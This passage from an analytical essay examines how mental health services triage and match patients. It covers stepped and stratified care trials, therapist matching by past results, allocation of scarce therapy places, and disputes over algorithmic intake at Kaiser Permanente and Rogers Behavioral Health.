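Many services put a notice at the top of the form that tells people in an emergency to call an ambulance or a crisis line. This helps people who know they are in danger, because calling gets them help faster than filling in a form. But it relies on patients to judge how urgently they need help, and the people least able to do this are often in the most danger.

Marcus would read the notice and carry on, because he thinks he is having the best fortnight of his life. A woman who believes her neighbours are poisoning her might agree that there is an emergency, but would call the police. Weilnhammer and colleagues note that people who don't recognise their illness may bring up their plans or suspicions without ever mentioning their mental health. Others know how bad they feel but don't think it counts. A man who has thought about suicide every day for six years may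 not see today as an emergency.

The notice can even do harm if the form offers nothing else. Someone who is suicidal may read that the form is not for her, close the page and call nobody, and the service will have no record that she was there. A better form would offer a button that starts a call, or let her leave a phone number and continue.

A question such as "Are you currently at risk?" has the same weakness as the notice, since it asks people to judge their own condition. Questions about facts work better for people who would judge wrongly. Marcus would deny being at risk, but he would happily report how long he slept last night, whether he felt tired afterwards and how much he has spent this month. The clinician can then recognise the risk that he can't, or the rules can flag it. This only works if the tool asks everyone these questions, including people whose first answers sound cheerful.

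It also helps to hear from someone other than the patient. Weilnhammer and colleagues wrote roughly a quarter of their messages from the point of view of a relative or another person, because some patients would be unlikely to start the conversation themselves. Self-referral forms assume that patients will. Marcus's girlfriend knows about the bikes, the credit cards and the three hours of sleep, and an intake page could give her a number to ring even if he never finishes the form.

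## Choosing a service or a therapist

Once a service knows roughly what is wrong with Dawn and how soon she needs help, it usually has to make two decisions about where to send her. It first chooses a level of care, such as guided self-help or weekly therapy, and then finds a particular person to provide it. I4, the student who wanted AI to pick "the most suitable therapist", described these as one decision. Many services hardly try to match patients with particular therapists, and patients get whoever is free.

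To choose a level of care, a service needs records of what past patients were like at intake, which treatment they had and whether they got better. To choose a therapist, it needs the same records for each therapist, along with their appointment calendars. A language model has none of this data unless someone gives it access. Without it, the model can still write a convincing explanation of why a certain therapist would suit Dawn, even if that therapist has no free appointments until June.

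Moore and colleagues oppose using language models as therapists, but suggest that a search agent built on a language model might help people find an available therapist. They did not test this, though it seems sensible because remote therapy has greatly increased the number of possible matches. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) audits the interventions that models recommend to clinicians, caregivers and patients. A patient who receives a good recommendation still has to find someone who offers the treatment.

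A search agent would probably start with online directories, where therapists tick boxes for the problems they treat. *Therapist-Level Moderators of Patient-Therapist Match Effectiveness in Community Psychotherapy* (Coyne, Constantino and colleagues, 2024) compared 40 American therapists' opinions of their own work with their patients' results. On average, the therapists overrated themselves on six of 12 types of problem. An agent that relies on directories will therefore give patients the same flattering self-descriptions more quickly.

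### Starting low or predicting who needs more

Talking Therapies mostly uses stepped care, in which patients start with a low-intensity treatment and move to a more intensive one if it fails. In stratified care, the service tries to predict at the outset who will need more, and sends those people straight to intensive treatment. The Canadian depression guideline, *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023 Update*, describes both as effective and cost-effective. Stepped care reserves scarce therapists for people who have shown they need them, but some patients must first go through a treatment that doesn't help. Stratified care can spare them that treatment if the prediction is right.

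Stepped care also needs a rule for moving people up. The German trial *Cost-effectiveness of guideline-based stepped and collaborative care versus treatment as usual* recommended more intensive treatment if a patient's depression had not improved by at least 20% since the last contact. If Dawn started at 13 on the PHQ-9, a score of 11 would move her up and a score of 10 would not. But a workbook might well improve her sleep and mood and bring her score down to 8 while she still ate lunch in her car, so stepped care can correct mistakes only if the questionnaire measures the right problem.

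*Stratified Care vs Stepped Care for Depression* (Delgadillo, Ali and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches at four Talking Therapies services in northern England. The trial randomly assigned 30 clinicians either to use a computer program that recommended a level of care or to follow the usual stepped approach. The clinicians assessed 951 patients who went on to start treatment. Low-intensity treatment meant up to eight half-hour sessions of supported self-help, and high-intensity treatment up to 20 hour-long sessions of therapy.

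The program used machine learning but no language model. It calculated the probability that a patient would recover from both depression and anxiety, using questionnaire scores for depression, anxiety, daily functioning and personality traits, plus employment status and ethnicity. It classed people with a poor outlook as "complex" and recommended high-intensity treatment immediately. It classed the others as "standard" and recommended starting with low-intensity treatment. A separate rule, in line with national guidelines, sent people with certain disorders, including social anxiety, straight to high-intensity treatment. This rule would have helped Dawn only if the clinician had already recognised her social anxiety.

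| Outcome | Stratified care | Stepped care |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered from depression | 52.3% | 45.1% |
| Recovered from depression, "standard" cases | 58.3% | 48.3% |
| Recovered from depression, "complex" cases | 39.4% | 33.8% |
| Recovered from anxiety | 49.4% | 46.2% |
| Had high-intensity treatment | 56.9% | 29.1% |
| Dropped out | 30.6% | 30.7% |

Stratified care produced about one extra recovery from depression for every 14 patients and cost £104.50 more per patient. Recovery meant a final PHQ-9 score below 10 and an improvement of at least six points. Stratified care is more likely than not to be cost-effective if the payer will spend more than £1,320 on each additional patient who improves, and 90% likely at £3,050. The differences for anxiety and for complex cases could be due to chance.

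The clear benefit was among standard cases, not the complex cases that were supposed to gain the most. The program started most standard cases on low-intensity treatment, much as stepped care would have done. Delgadillo and colleagues plausibly suggest that stratified care may have worked simply because more people got high-intensity therapy. If so, a service could get the same benefit by hiring more therapists, without any algorithm. A better test of the predictions would give both groups the same number of high-intensity places.

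The trial also has smaller problems. Patients in the stratified group were somewhat more depressed at the start, although the researchers adjusted for this. Their treatment also lasted longer on average, so their final scores were recorded later. Finally, 95% of the patients were White, so the trial shows very little about how well a prediction that uses ethnicity works for anyone else.

Clinicians who used the program assessed more patients in the same weekly hours, partly because clinicians without it sometimes had to consult colleagues or supervisors before deciding.

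### Matching by past results

Constantino, Boswell and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Matching Therapists to Patients vs Assignment as Usual*, tested something much closer to what I4 had in mind. At six clinics in Cleveland, Ohio, they first compared questionnaires that at least 15 past patients of each therapist had filled in before and after treatment. The questionnaire covered 12 areas, such as depression, panic, sleep and substance misuse, and the researchers rated each therapist as effective, neutral or ineffective in each one.

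New patients filled in the same questionnaire. The researchers randomly assigned some to a therapist whose record suited their worst problems. Clinics assigned the rest as usual, based on therapists' availability, office location and stated specialities. Neither patients nor therapists knew who had been matched. Most therapists treated patients from both groups, so the matched patients did not simply get better therapists.

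Among the 218 patients in the main analysis, those with a match improved more. The difference was 0.75 standard deviations for overall symptoms and functioning, 0.50 for general distress and 0.60 for the patient's worst problem. Psychologists usually call 0.5 a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. These differences are impressive, considering that the researchers changed only who provided the therapy.

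However, Coyne and colleagues report that only 9.1% of the matched patients got an ideal match, a therapist with a strong record in all three of their worst problems. The largest group, 58.6%, saw a therapist with no particular strength in those problems but no weakness in any area. Even these patients did better than unmatched ones, by 0.75 standard deviations in overall symptoms and functioning. Among patients assigned as usual, about a third saw a therapist who would not have qualified as a match at any level.

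For most people, matching meant avoiding a therapist with a record of poor results. Services can spot a weakness more easily than they can find the perfect therapist for everyone. Matching also reduced distress much more when therapists had at least one strength and one weakness than when they were more consistent, so a service whose therapists are all reasonably good at everything may gain little from matching.

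There are reasons for caution. The researchers randomised 288 people but left out 70 who withdrew or provided no data after the start. They followed patients for 16 weeks at most, and nearly nine in ten patients were White. One researcher works for a company called Outcome Referrals. The original paper describes "ineffective" therapists as those whose patients got worse on average, while Coyne and colleagues describe them as those whose patients improved less than expected. A manager who wants to stop sending a therapist patients with panic attacks needs to know which definition was used.

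Matching of this kind depends on collecting results from every therapist's patients, and the review *Routine Outcome Monitoring and Clinical Feedback in Psychotherapy* says that its feasibility in ordinary services needs more attention. Talking Therapies already has some of these results because its patients fill in the PHQ-9 at every session. Yet in Delgadillo and colleagues' trial, patients went to the first available clinician. PHQ-9 scores alone would also not show which therapists are good at treating social anxiety. Newly qualified therapists have no record, and they could never build one if a system sent patients only to therapists with proven results.

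### Identity and preferences

Many patients care about things that outcome records don't cover. Williams, Farquharson and colleagues (2016), in *Patient preference in psychological treatment and associations with self-reported outcome*, surveyed 14,587 people having psychological treatment from the NHS in England and Wales, and 86% had a preference about at least one aspect of their treatment.

The evidence that patients do better with a therapist of the same ethnicity is weak. *A Review of Reviews Assessing Patient–Provider Racial and Ethnic Concordance* (Jackson, Apilado and Koehlmoos, 2025) examined ten reviews, none of which included a randomised trial, and found mixed results. The largest review, by Cabral and Smith, covered 154 studies and found little difference in treatment outcomes, though the effects were larger for Black clients. Another found that young people were less likely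 to drop out if their therapist shared their ethnicity.

The evidence on gender is no clearer. The scoping review *Impact of patient–provider gender concordance on mental health outcomes* covers 17 studies of general mental health patients, and only two found consistent benefits of gender matching for both men and women. Another found that poor Black patients were more likely to drop out if their therapist was the same gender. Most of the others found benefits for some patients but not others.

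Identity can matter a great deal to some people even when its average effect is near zero. According to *Just ethnic matching?*, a study of British universities, ethnic minority patients who want a therapist of the same background tend to hope for someone with similar experiences. The mainly LGBTQ+ clients whom Quan and colleagues interviewed felt much the same. One wanted "a therapist who actually understands our lived realities" and cared little about certificates from multicultural training, whereas therapists tended to emphasise formal credentials.

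These clients often relied on recommendations from friends and community groups, partly because of bad experiences with official services. Quan and colleagues also found that standard intake procedures oversimplified people's identities. They suggest that an AI system could help clients explain what they are looking for, show more information about therapists, and include endorsements from community organisations that clients trust. They showed people mock-ups of possible features and didn't test whether such a system would find better therapists.

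Some of the information these clients want is about therapists' private lives. A gay therapist may be happy to see gay clients but not want to be listed as gay in a search filter. Patients' wishes are also hard to guess. Someone from a small immigrant community may want a therapist who speaks her language, or one who doesn't know her family. The tool should ask her what she prefers and let her say that she doesn't mind, even though a language model could easily infer her background from the conversation and choose for her.

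Giving patients a choice seems to help a little. *The impact of patient choice on uptake, adherence, and outcomes* (Johnson, Radunz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies, mostly of depression. Depression improved slightly more, by 0.17 standard deviations, when people chose their treatment or got the one they preferred. The odds of dropping out were about one and a half times as high when they did not. Most of these studies offered a choice between medication and therapy, or between types of therapy, so they don't show the effect of choosing a therapist. But asking patients what they prefer takes almost no effort, and with dropout around 30%, even a modest effect would be worthwhile.

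### When everyone wants the same therapist

So far, the best therapist for a patient has meant the one who gives that patient the best chance of recovery. But therapists have limited places. In this invented example, Dawn is waiting with two others, Owen and Ruth. Two therapists, Hall and Mensah, each have one place for individual therapy. A third, Lowe, runs a group with room for all three patients. Suppose the service somehow knows each person's chance of recovery.

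| | Hall (one place) | Mensah (one place) | Lowe's group (three places) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawn | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| Owen | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Ruth | 60% | 50% | 40% |

All three would do best with Hall. If they choose in turn, Dawn sees Hall, Owen sees Mensah and Ruth joins the group, and the service can expect 1.40 recoveries (0.70 + 0.30 + 0.40). If Owen sees Hall and Dawn sees Mensah, with Ruth still in the group, the expected number rises to 1.65. Over 100 such trios, that is 25 more expected recoveries.

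Although Dawn has the best chance with Hall, the place is better given to Owen, because she has a good alternative and he does not. Her chance falls by 10 percentage points, while his rises by 35. A tool that assesses each patient separately will not account for this difference, however accurate its predictions are.

The right recommendation for Dawn therefore depends on whose interests the tool serves. If it works for her, it should recommend Hall. If it works for the service and all its patients, it should recommend Mensah. An insurer or other payer may want something else. Suppose individual therapy costs £1,200 and a place in the group costs £300. Sending all three patients to the group costs £900 and produces 0.95 expected recoveries, or about £950 per recovery. The allocation with the most expected recoveries costs £2,700, or about £1,640 per recovery. A payer who looks only at the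 cost per recovery would choose the group for everyone, and fewer people would get better. Each extra recovery from the better allocation costs about £2,570, and someone has to decide whether that is too much, rather than leave the decision hidden in the software's settings.

In all three cases, Dawn might see the same message, that the recommendation fits her answers. Complaints about misplaced patients at Kaiser Permanente and Rogers Behavioral Health, two American providers, suggest that the worry is not just theoretical. A clinic should ask vendors what their tool is designed to maximise and whether they earn money from referrals to particular services. It should also tell patients when a shortage of places has affected the recommendation. If Dawn learns that Hall might suit her slightly better but has no other place for three months, she can decide whether to wait.

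Real services don't know anyone's chances this precisely. A therapist who helps 65% of patients in the long run could easily have helped anywhere from 40% to almost 90% of the last 15. A ten-point difference between two therapists may therefore be due to chance, and software that treats it as fact will move patients around for no reason. Constantino and colleagues' three broad ratings are probably a more honest use of such data.

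People looking for support online care about the supporter's gender, age and experience, according to the simulation study *Exploring Trade-Offs for Online Mental Health Matching*. Each preference reduces the number of suitable supporters and may lengthen the wait. Before a service lets people filter by these preferences, simulation is a good way to estimate how much longer they would wait.

### Whether people follow the referral

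A good recommendation helps only if the patient acts on it. In 2021, Kosyluk, Baeder and colleagues offered American adults Tabatha, a chatbot that followed fixed rules and did not use a language model (*Mental Distress, Label Avoidance, and Use of a Mental Health Chatbot*, 2024). Tabatha gave people the PHQ-9, told them their score and suggested resources to match.

Of the 329 people in the analysis, 222 agreed to try the chatbot Tabatha and 168 finished the questionnaire. Two weeks later, Tabatha sent a follow-up message to the 56 people who had agreed to one. Nine responded. Five of them said they had used the resources, and all five found them helpful.

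The low figure of five out of 222 may be an undercount, because people who didn't reply may also have used the resources. The participants were survey-takers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and only a quarter said they were in distress, so many had no reason to follow a referral. Tabatha gave even people with severe depression only the contact details of crisis services and a link to another resource. The study therefore shows very little about whether patients would go to an appointment that a chatbot had booked for them. It is more relevant to general chatbots that tell users to consider seeing a therapist and leave them to find one.

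Among people in distress, those who most wanted to avoid the label of mental illness were more likely to try the chatbot. They may be the least likely to ring a clinic, so a chatbot could reach people whom services usually miss. But it would then have to get them to see a person, which they have been avoiding.

Kosyluk and colleagues also found that only 63 of the 222 people gave a phone number. Those who refused most often said their contact details were private. A clinic would probably get more numbers, because people who refer themselves expect a call.

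The most useful thing an intake tool can do is offer a specific appointment before the conversation ends. The German trial's organisers set up an online platform that showed which providers had free places. A list like that may do more than a language model to get people into treatment. The service should then count how many people attend a first appointment, since the number of referrals sent is a very poor measure of whether anyone got help.

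### Saying no

Patients also need a way to refuse or change a recommendation. In Delgadillo and colleagues' trial, the clinicians who used the program had an extra hour of training, which included how to go through the options with the patient, explain the recommendation and the reasons for it, ask about concerns, and agree a plan together. The final decision matched the recommendation for 89.7% of the 583 patients and differed for about 60.

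This figure is hard to interpret. The recommendations may have been good, or patients and clinicians may have found it difficult to disagree with a computer. It would help to know how often patients asked for something different and whether they got it. Services can easily record this, and they should be as concerned about a refusal rate close to zero as about a very high one.

When software presents the recommendation without a clinician, the screen should give the reason for it, at least one alternative and the wait for each. It should also include a button that connects people who think the recommendation is wrong to a member of staff. This would have given the patient in Kingston who felt that the AI had diagnosed depression instead of ADHD a way to object. People who press the button should keep their place in the queue, or they will learn to accept whatever the software offers.

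Staff should also read the reasons people give. Suppose the software offers Dawn a place in Lowe's Tuesday evening group, and she declines because she can't imagine anything worse than sitting in a circle with eight strangers looking at her. A badly designed system would record that she had refused treatment and close her referral. A clinician who read her reason would probably realise that she has social anxiety.

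## Disputed intake systems at Kaiser Permanente and Rogers Behavioral Health

Therapists at Kaiser Permanente in Northern California have gone on strike partly over who decides where a new patient goes. Licensed clinicians used to make that decision over the phone. Kaiser now relies largely on call-centre staff who follow a script, and on an online form called the e-visit. The therapists' union describes the e-visit as a multiple-choice questionnaire algorithm, and Kaiser denies using AI to make clinical decisions, though press reports often present the dispute as one about AI. At Rogers Behavioral Health, a Wisconsin-based provider with facilities in ten states, staff have complained about an intake chatbot and a voice agent that do use AI.

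### From a clinician's call to a script

The National Union of Healthcare Workers (NUHW, 2026) gave the fullest account of the change at Kaiser in a complaint it sent to state and federal regulators on 20 July 2026. The union represents about 2,400 Kaiser therapists, psychologists and social workers in the region and was negotiating their contract at the time, so it had an interest in making the new system look bad.

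Under the old system, people who phoned for help spoke to a licensed triage clinician, usually for 10 to 15 minutes. The clinician took a brief history, asked about self-harm and harm to others, and made a preliminary diagnosis. Callers might then go to an emergency room, get an urgent appointment within 48 hours or a routine one within 10 business days, or see a specialist team. New triage clinicians spent four weeks watching an experienced colleague and generally needed about a year to become fully competent.

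In January 2024 Kaiser began assigning these calls to telephone service representatives, who generally need only a high school diploma. They read out set questions about symptoms and suicidal thoughts, and an algorithm uses the answers to choose the next step. If the answers suggest self-harm or harm to others, the representative transfers the caller to a licensed clinician. Otherwise, the representative books an appointment or refers the caller to an outside company. NUHW says that these calls typically last less than three minutes and that, according to therapists, no clinician reviews the result.

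The triage team at Kaiser's Walnut Creek centre has shrunk from nine clinicians to three, according to NPR's *AI in the mental health care workforce is met with fear, pushback*. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a clinical social worker in Oakland who had done triage since 2019, told NPR that Kaiser moved her to other duties in May 2025.

The union had already complained twice about scripted phone triage. Courthouse News' *Kaiser accused of illegally using clerical staff, algorithms to triage suicidal patients* (2025) covers the first complaint, made in April 2025 about Southern California. The second, made that July, was about Northern California. The 2026 complaint is mainly about the e-visit, which Kaiser introduced in late 2023.

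### Four test runs

Patients log in to Kaiser's website and choose "Anxiety and Depression" from a list of symptoms. They confirm that they live in Northern California and are not already seeing a therapist or psychiatrist. They then answer up to 15 questions on three pages, eight from the PHQ-9 and all seven from the GAD-7. A recommendation appears within seconds.

For the complaint, Kaiser members filled in the form four times between April and June 2026, each time with answers that matched a different level of severity.

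| Depression score | Anxiety score | What the e-visit recommended |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (minimal) | 1 (minimal) | Stress management support, self-care apps and health classes, with the option of contacting the local clinic |
| 7 (mild) | 7 (mild) | A virtual therapy programme from Meru Health |
| 14 (moderate) | 13 (moderate) | The same virtual therapy programme |
| 24 (severe) | 21 (severe) | Virtual therapy from another company, Two Chairs, or a Kaiser therapist, with no time frame |

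The depression score doubled between the second and third runs, but the offer stayed the same. The only alternative was a button for people who did not want to book. *Mental health workers say algorithmic triage is hurting patients* (Romeo, 2026) describes Meru Health's programme as 12 weeks of short videos and activities in an app, with up to four remote sessions with a therapist. People who read "virtual therapy" on the screen may well expect weekly sessions.

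Starting patients on low-intensity treatment can be reasonable. NHS Talking Therapies does it with most of its patients, but only after a clinician has assessed them. Dawn, with scores of 13 and 6, would probably be offered Meru Health too, without any clinician having heard about the lunches in her car.

The scores in the severe run, 24 and 21, are the highest the form allows, so the tester must have reported every problem nearly every day. NUHW objects that someone this ill may need an appointment within 48 hours. If the algorithm uses total scores, as it appears to, no set of answers would produce a recommendation for urgent care. The booking page may have offered early appointments, but the union did not report which dates were available.

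In the minimal run, the form ended after the first page, which asks only about loss of interest, low mood, nervousness and uncontrollable worry. Marcus, who hardly sleeps and is probably manic, scored 0 for loss of interest and 1 for low mood, the same depression total as in this run. If he isn't anxious either, the form would probably end before the question about sleep and suggest a self-care app. Harimandir Khalsa, a triage clinician at Walnut Creek, told Romeo that "a little app isn't going to help" in almost exactly this case, a manic patient who can't sleep.

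Four runs show that the form can produce these recommendations, but not how often it sends real patients to the wrong place. The testers tried each level of severity once and always kept the depression and anxiety scores close together, so they did not find out what the form recommends for someone who is severely depressed but hardly anxious. They also didn't ask a clinician to triage the same cases for comparison.

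### The missing question

Kaiser left out the PHQ-9 question about thoughts of death or self-harm. The problem is that the form has no other question about suicide. NUHW's complaint that the omission alters a validated questionnaire is weak as a criticism of how the form measures depression, because researchers such as Lin use the same eight questions, the PHQ-8, as a standalone measure.

Kaiser instead relies on a notice at the start, which says that the e-visit is for non-urgent concerns only. It tells people in an emergency to call 911 or go to the nearest hospital, and people with thoughts of harming themselves, extreme changes in mood or psychotic symptoms to phone their local mental health clinic. Patients therefore have to recognise their own danger, and NUHW points out that people with psychosis may be unable to. Kaiser cannot tell from the form whether a patient who clicks past the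 notice is suicidal.

If nobody would read the answer promptly, sending suicidal patients to the phone could be safer than asking the question. But Kaiser has not publicly given this reason for the omission, and it could have used the question to trigger an immediate call.

In February 2025, California's Department of Managed Health Care, which regulates health plans, found that Kaiser had failed to show enough oversight to ensure that mental health patients received proper screening, assessment and treatment for suicide risk. NUHW says the department cited Kaiser for "this precise violation", but that overstates the match, because the passage NUHW quotes is about quality assurance and does not mention the e-visit. Still, Kaiser had known of the regulator's concern for more than a year when the testers found no question about suicide on the form.

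### Does anyone read the answers?

Kaiser said in a December 2025 blog post that a health care professional reviews a member's e-visit answers and that the member gets a reply within four hours. But NUHW's timestamped screenshots show recommendations appearing almost at once. The union's conclusion that no clinician could have reviewed the answers first is hard to dispute.

The blog post may be wrong about mental health. According to CalMatters' *Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients* (2026), the post describes e-visits for about 30 health concerns, and Kaiser may handle depression differently from acne. A clinician might also read the answers later and send a message. NUHW doesn't say whether Kaiser contacted any of the testers in the next four hours. That would have been easy to report and more informative than the timestamps. But even a prompt review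 could come too late for a patient who has already booked the wrong programme or given up.

The form tells patients that their answers will "provide important health information to your doctor". It also warns that treatment decisions depend on the answers and can be harmful if the answers are inaccurate. Most people would take this to mean that a doctor sees their answers before they receive a recommendation.

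### Kaiser's replies

Lena Howland, a Kaiser spokesperson, told CalMatters that the e-visit "does not use AI to diagnose patients, make clinical decisions, or determine medical necessity". She said licensed professionals still make the clinical decisions, but gave no further details about the technology. In a statement for KQED's *‘Unacceptable’: San Francisco Officials Question Kaiser’s Approach to AI in Mental Health* (2026), Kaiser said the e-visit connects members to care more quickly and is "an additional path to getting care". Every screen shows a phone number where patients can reach a live person. Kaiser added that it trains the clerical staff who book appointments to pass emergencies on to clinicians.

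All of this could be true and still not answer the union's main objection. A questionnaire algorithm is not AI in the ordinary sense, so Kaiser can truthfully deny using AI while letting software choose what to offer a patient. The union has also blurred the difference. In a July fact sheet, NUHW (2026) says call-centre staff feed answers into "an AI algorithm", but its complaint more carefully calls the e-visit an automated algorithm. The state law the union cites covers both AI and automated algorithms.

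Kaiser and the union also seem to disagree about what counts as a clinical decision. Kaiser could argue that the e-visit only suggests options, which patients can ignore and call instead. But NUHW says that members can't get covered therapy without a referral from Kaiser, and the patient with moderate scores had only one therapy programme to choose from. Another Kaiser spokesperson, Kathleen Chambers, told Romeo that licensed clinicians make both triage and treatment decisions. That is hard to reconcile with a recommendation that arrives in seconds, unless Kaiser means that clinicians wrote the rules.

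Kaiser also denies that it wants to replace therapists. In a message to staff on 16 March, Kaiser Permanente (2026) said it had increased the number of licensed mental health clinicians in Northern California by 25% in five years and had never laid any off there. It also said that AI "does not replace human assessment". These figures do not contradict the complaint about triage, because Kaiser can hire more therapists while moving clinicians off triage, as Marcucci-Morris says happened to her.

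The dispute may yet become one about AI. In a statement to NPR reported in April, Kaiser said it was evaluating Limbic to help members get into care, but was not using it. Limbic is a British company whose chatbot many Talking Therapies services use.

Outsiders know little about Kaiser's system because the company has disclosed little about it. Its executives declined to attend a hearing on the subject in San Francisco on 21 July. The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs and patient care* (2026) reports that, when asked about its tools for monitoring call-centre nurses, the company said it does not share specifics of internal technology for security and operational reasons. Publishing the scoring rules of a questionnaire that thousands of its members can fill in seems unlikely to harm Kaiser.

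### What Kaiser's clinicians have seen

Several clinicians say the new system makes serious mistakes. Khalsa told Romeo that she had seen it cause delays of weeks and miss self-harm or a previous suicide attempt. Up to a third of her almost two dozen calls on a typical day are with patients who have struggled to get appropriate care. Melissa Stevens, a psychologist in a chronic-pain programme, refers patients with intense depression or delusions to psychiatry. Some told her that nobody had contacted them, or that they had ended up in group classes when they needed more. She often has to phone a person to get a referral through.

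These accounts deserve attention because the clinicians meet the patients and can see what the software missed, but the patients they meet are an unusual selection. Someone who filled in the e-visit, liked the Meru Health programme and got better has no reason to call Khalsa. All three Kaiser clinicians Romeo quotes by name are also describing a system that has changed their own jobs, and his article appeared in Capital & Main, a news outlet that discloses funding from NUHW.

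Marcucci-Morris told CalMatters that the patients she sees are now much more severely ill, which she blames on the new triage. She typically meets them about two weeks after they are triaged as able to wait. Under-triage could explain the change, but it would also happen if the system worked perfectly, because the patients with milder cases who used to see her would now be using an app. To tell which explanation is right, Kaiser would have to check how many of her patients should have had an urgent appointment.

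Kaiser has not published error rates for the e-visit, the scripted calls or the old calls with licensed clinicians, so nobody outside the company can say whether triage has become less accurate. A three-minute scripted call seems unlikely to match a 15-minute call with a trained clinician, but an online form might reach people who would never have phoned.

Both sides can cite Kaiser's record. In 2023 Kaiser agreed to a $50 million fine and $150 million of investment after the state found serious delays in mental health care. In February 2026 it agreed with the US Department of Labor to pay more than $28 million to patients who had gone outside its network for mental health care between 2021 and 2024. According to the settlement announcement, as quoted by Romeo, Kaiser had "used patient responses to questionnaires to improperly prevent patients from receiving care".

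Chambers replied that the federal case did not involve AI. That may well be right, but if a questionnaire keeps a patient out of therapy, the harm is the same whether it uses AI or simple scoring. Most of the period covered by the settlement came before the e-visit, so the settlement does not establish whether the e-visit was at fault. The previous system had problems too. The state had fined Kaiser $4 million over long waits in 2014 and noted a jump in complaints in 2021, when licensed clinicians were still doing the triage. Kaiser has largely blamed such problems on a shortage of therapists.

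### The strike and the contract

About 2,400 mental health professionals went on strike for a day on 18 March 2026, and more than 23,000 Kaiser nurses joined them, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Their grievances included the loss of licensed triage and proposals to reduce the time they had for writing notes and answering patients' messages, so the size of the strike doesn't show how many of them were worried about AI.

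The contract dispute is partly over a sentence in Kaiser's agreement with its therapists in Southern California, which says that the purpose of new technology, including AI, "is not to replace but to assist" them. NUHW says that Kaiser refused the same wording in the north because it wanted "flexibility". In August, Kaiser Permanente's *NUHW bargaining next steps* (2026) repeated the company's offer of a joint committee in which clinicians and union representatives would help shape recommendations on AI. The union calls the committee powerless because Kaiser could veto the union's choice of members and ignore the committee's advice.

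Neither proposal would do much to help a patient filling in the e-visit. The disputed sentence protects therapists' jobs, which is a reasonable goal for a union, but it doesn't require a clinician to read patients' answers. A term requiring a clinician to read them within a fixed time would address the complaint more directly.

Four days of mediation in August brought no progress, according to NUHW's *Following Special Hearing, San Francisco Becomes First City to Pass Resolution* (2026). Therapists had authorised a three-day strike but had not set a date. On 1 September San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted unanimously to urge Kaiser to withdraw its proposals on AI, layoffs and control over how clinicians provide care. The supervisors can't dictate a labour contract, but the city, its school district and other local public employers paid Kaiser $508 million in premiums last year.

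KALW's *SF Supervisors push back on Kaiser’s use of AI in mental health* (2026) reports that Kaiser repeated after the vote that it "does not use AI to make clinical decisions or replace licensed clinicians". The two sides had not yet scheduled their next session. The state regulator had told CalMatters in July that it was investigating the e-visit complaint and that the details were confidential. It also said that no union had previously filed a complaint against a health plan over algorithms and AI in mental health care.

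### Rogers Behavioral Health

Rogers announced a partnership in late 2024 with Limbic, whose intake tools include a chatbot and a voice agent. In a case study published no later than August 2025, Limbic said the tools provided "real-time routing and prioritization based on AI-generated clinical intelligence". That sounds like more than collecting answers for a clinician, but it isn't clear from this marketing language who makes the final decision.

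Staff told Romeo that more patients had arrived in the wrong programme since then. Erin Quinlan, a behavioural specialist in Madison, described a patient at very severe risk of suicide who needed a hospital bed. Rogers admitted the patient to intensive outpatient care, the lowest level of care in her building. She estimated that her typical group class, usually at least eight people, includes at least one who shouldn't be there. Some of these patients become overwhelmed, and she has seen them scream or try to leave the facility.

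Kate Zolandz, who worked as a therapist at Rogers in West Allis for four years, also noticed more wrong placements after Rogers adopted Limbic. She was particularly struck by an apparent lack of screening for past aggression. Rogers could check this by looking at the questions, which makes it more useful than a general impression of decline.

A Rogers spokesperson told Romeo that the tool gathers information and gives staff more time for patients, and that only Rogers's licensed clinicians decide whom to admit, where to place them and how to treat them. Limbic did not comment, though Romeo asked several times.

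Rogers and its staff could both be right. If Limbic's tool did not ask about past aggression, a clinician could approve the wrong group because the report contained nothing alarming. In its reply, Rogers does not rule this out, nor does it say how long clinicians spend on each case or how often they depart from the software's suggestions.

The staff accounts don't establish that Limbic caused the problem either. Neither woman had figures from before the partnership, and a shortage of beds or a change in staffing could also put patients in the wrong programme. Quinlan's suicidal patient is a single case, and Romeo does not report what the patient told the software or what the clinician saw. The dispute also involves a union. Workers at West Allis voted 54 to 4 in April 2026 to join NUHW, and several told Romeo they wanted to know exactly how Rogers uses AI. By late August Rogers had not agreed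 to negotiate with them.

Rogers could investigate without waiting for a contract. For patients who had to change programme soon after admission, it could compare their answers to Limbic with the report the clinician received and the clinician's decision. If the warning signs were in the patient's answers but not in the report, the fault is probably in the software. If they were in the report, Rogers should find out why the clinician approved the placement.

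## Who is responsible for an intake decision

Ray, another invented patient, is 51. His health plan directs him to a clinic that uses a language model at intake. He types that he tried to end his life in 2021, after his divorce, and that his brother found him. He adds that he doesn't feel that way now. The handover summary reads "no current suicidal thoughts" and leaves out the 2021 attempt. A clinician reads the summary and approves a routine appointment in three weeks. On the sixteenth day, Ray tries to end his life again and survives.

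When the clinic investigates, everyone has an excuse that is partly true. The developer never promised perfect summaries, and a licensed clinician approved this one. The clinician approved what the software showed her. The clinic had a professional check every case. The health plan, which pays for Ray's care, didn't choose the software.

### What each of them could have prevented

| | What they could have known | What they could have done |
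|---|---|---|
| Developer | How often its summaries leave out a suicide attempt that a patient has mentioned | Copy any such mention into the summary word for word |
| Clinic | That reviewers saw only summaries, and how long they spent on each | Ask for the omission rate before buying, show reviewers the patient's answers, give them more time |
| Reviewing clinician | That the summary covered only current thoughts | Open the transcript, or ring Ray and ask |
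| Health plan | How long its members wait, and what the clinic's review consists of | Pay for proper reviews and for enough urgent appointments |

The easiest fix was to add a fixed question, "Have you ever tried to end your life?", and record the answer without a language model rewriting it. The PHQ-9 would not have helped, because it covers only the past two weeks. Either the developer or the clinic could have added the question in an afternoon, so they seem to bear most of the responsibility.

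The clinician's share of the responsibility depends on her working conditions. If the transcript was one click away and she had ten minutes, she should have noticed that the summary didn't cover past attempts. If the clinic gave her 60 summaries to approve in three hours, it had decided in advance that she wouldn't open many transcripts. The health plan is least directly involved in the mistake, but if it pays for so few appointments that everyone waits three weeks, even a perfect summary might not have got Ray an earlier appointment.

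Someone can be responsible for an intake decision without being legally liable for it. To win a negligence claim, Ray would generally have to show that someone owed him a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard, and caused his injury by doing so. Causation may be the hardest to show, because a clinician who knew about an attempt five years ago would probably have asked more questions but might still have booked a routine appointment.

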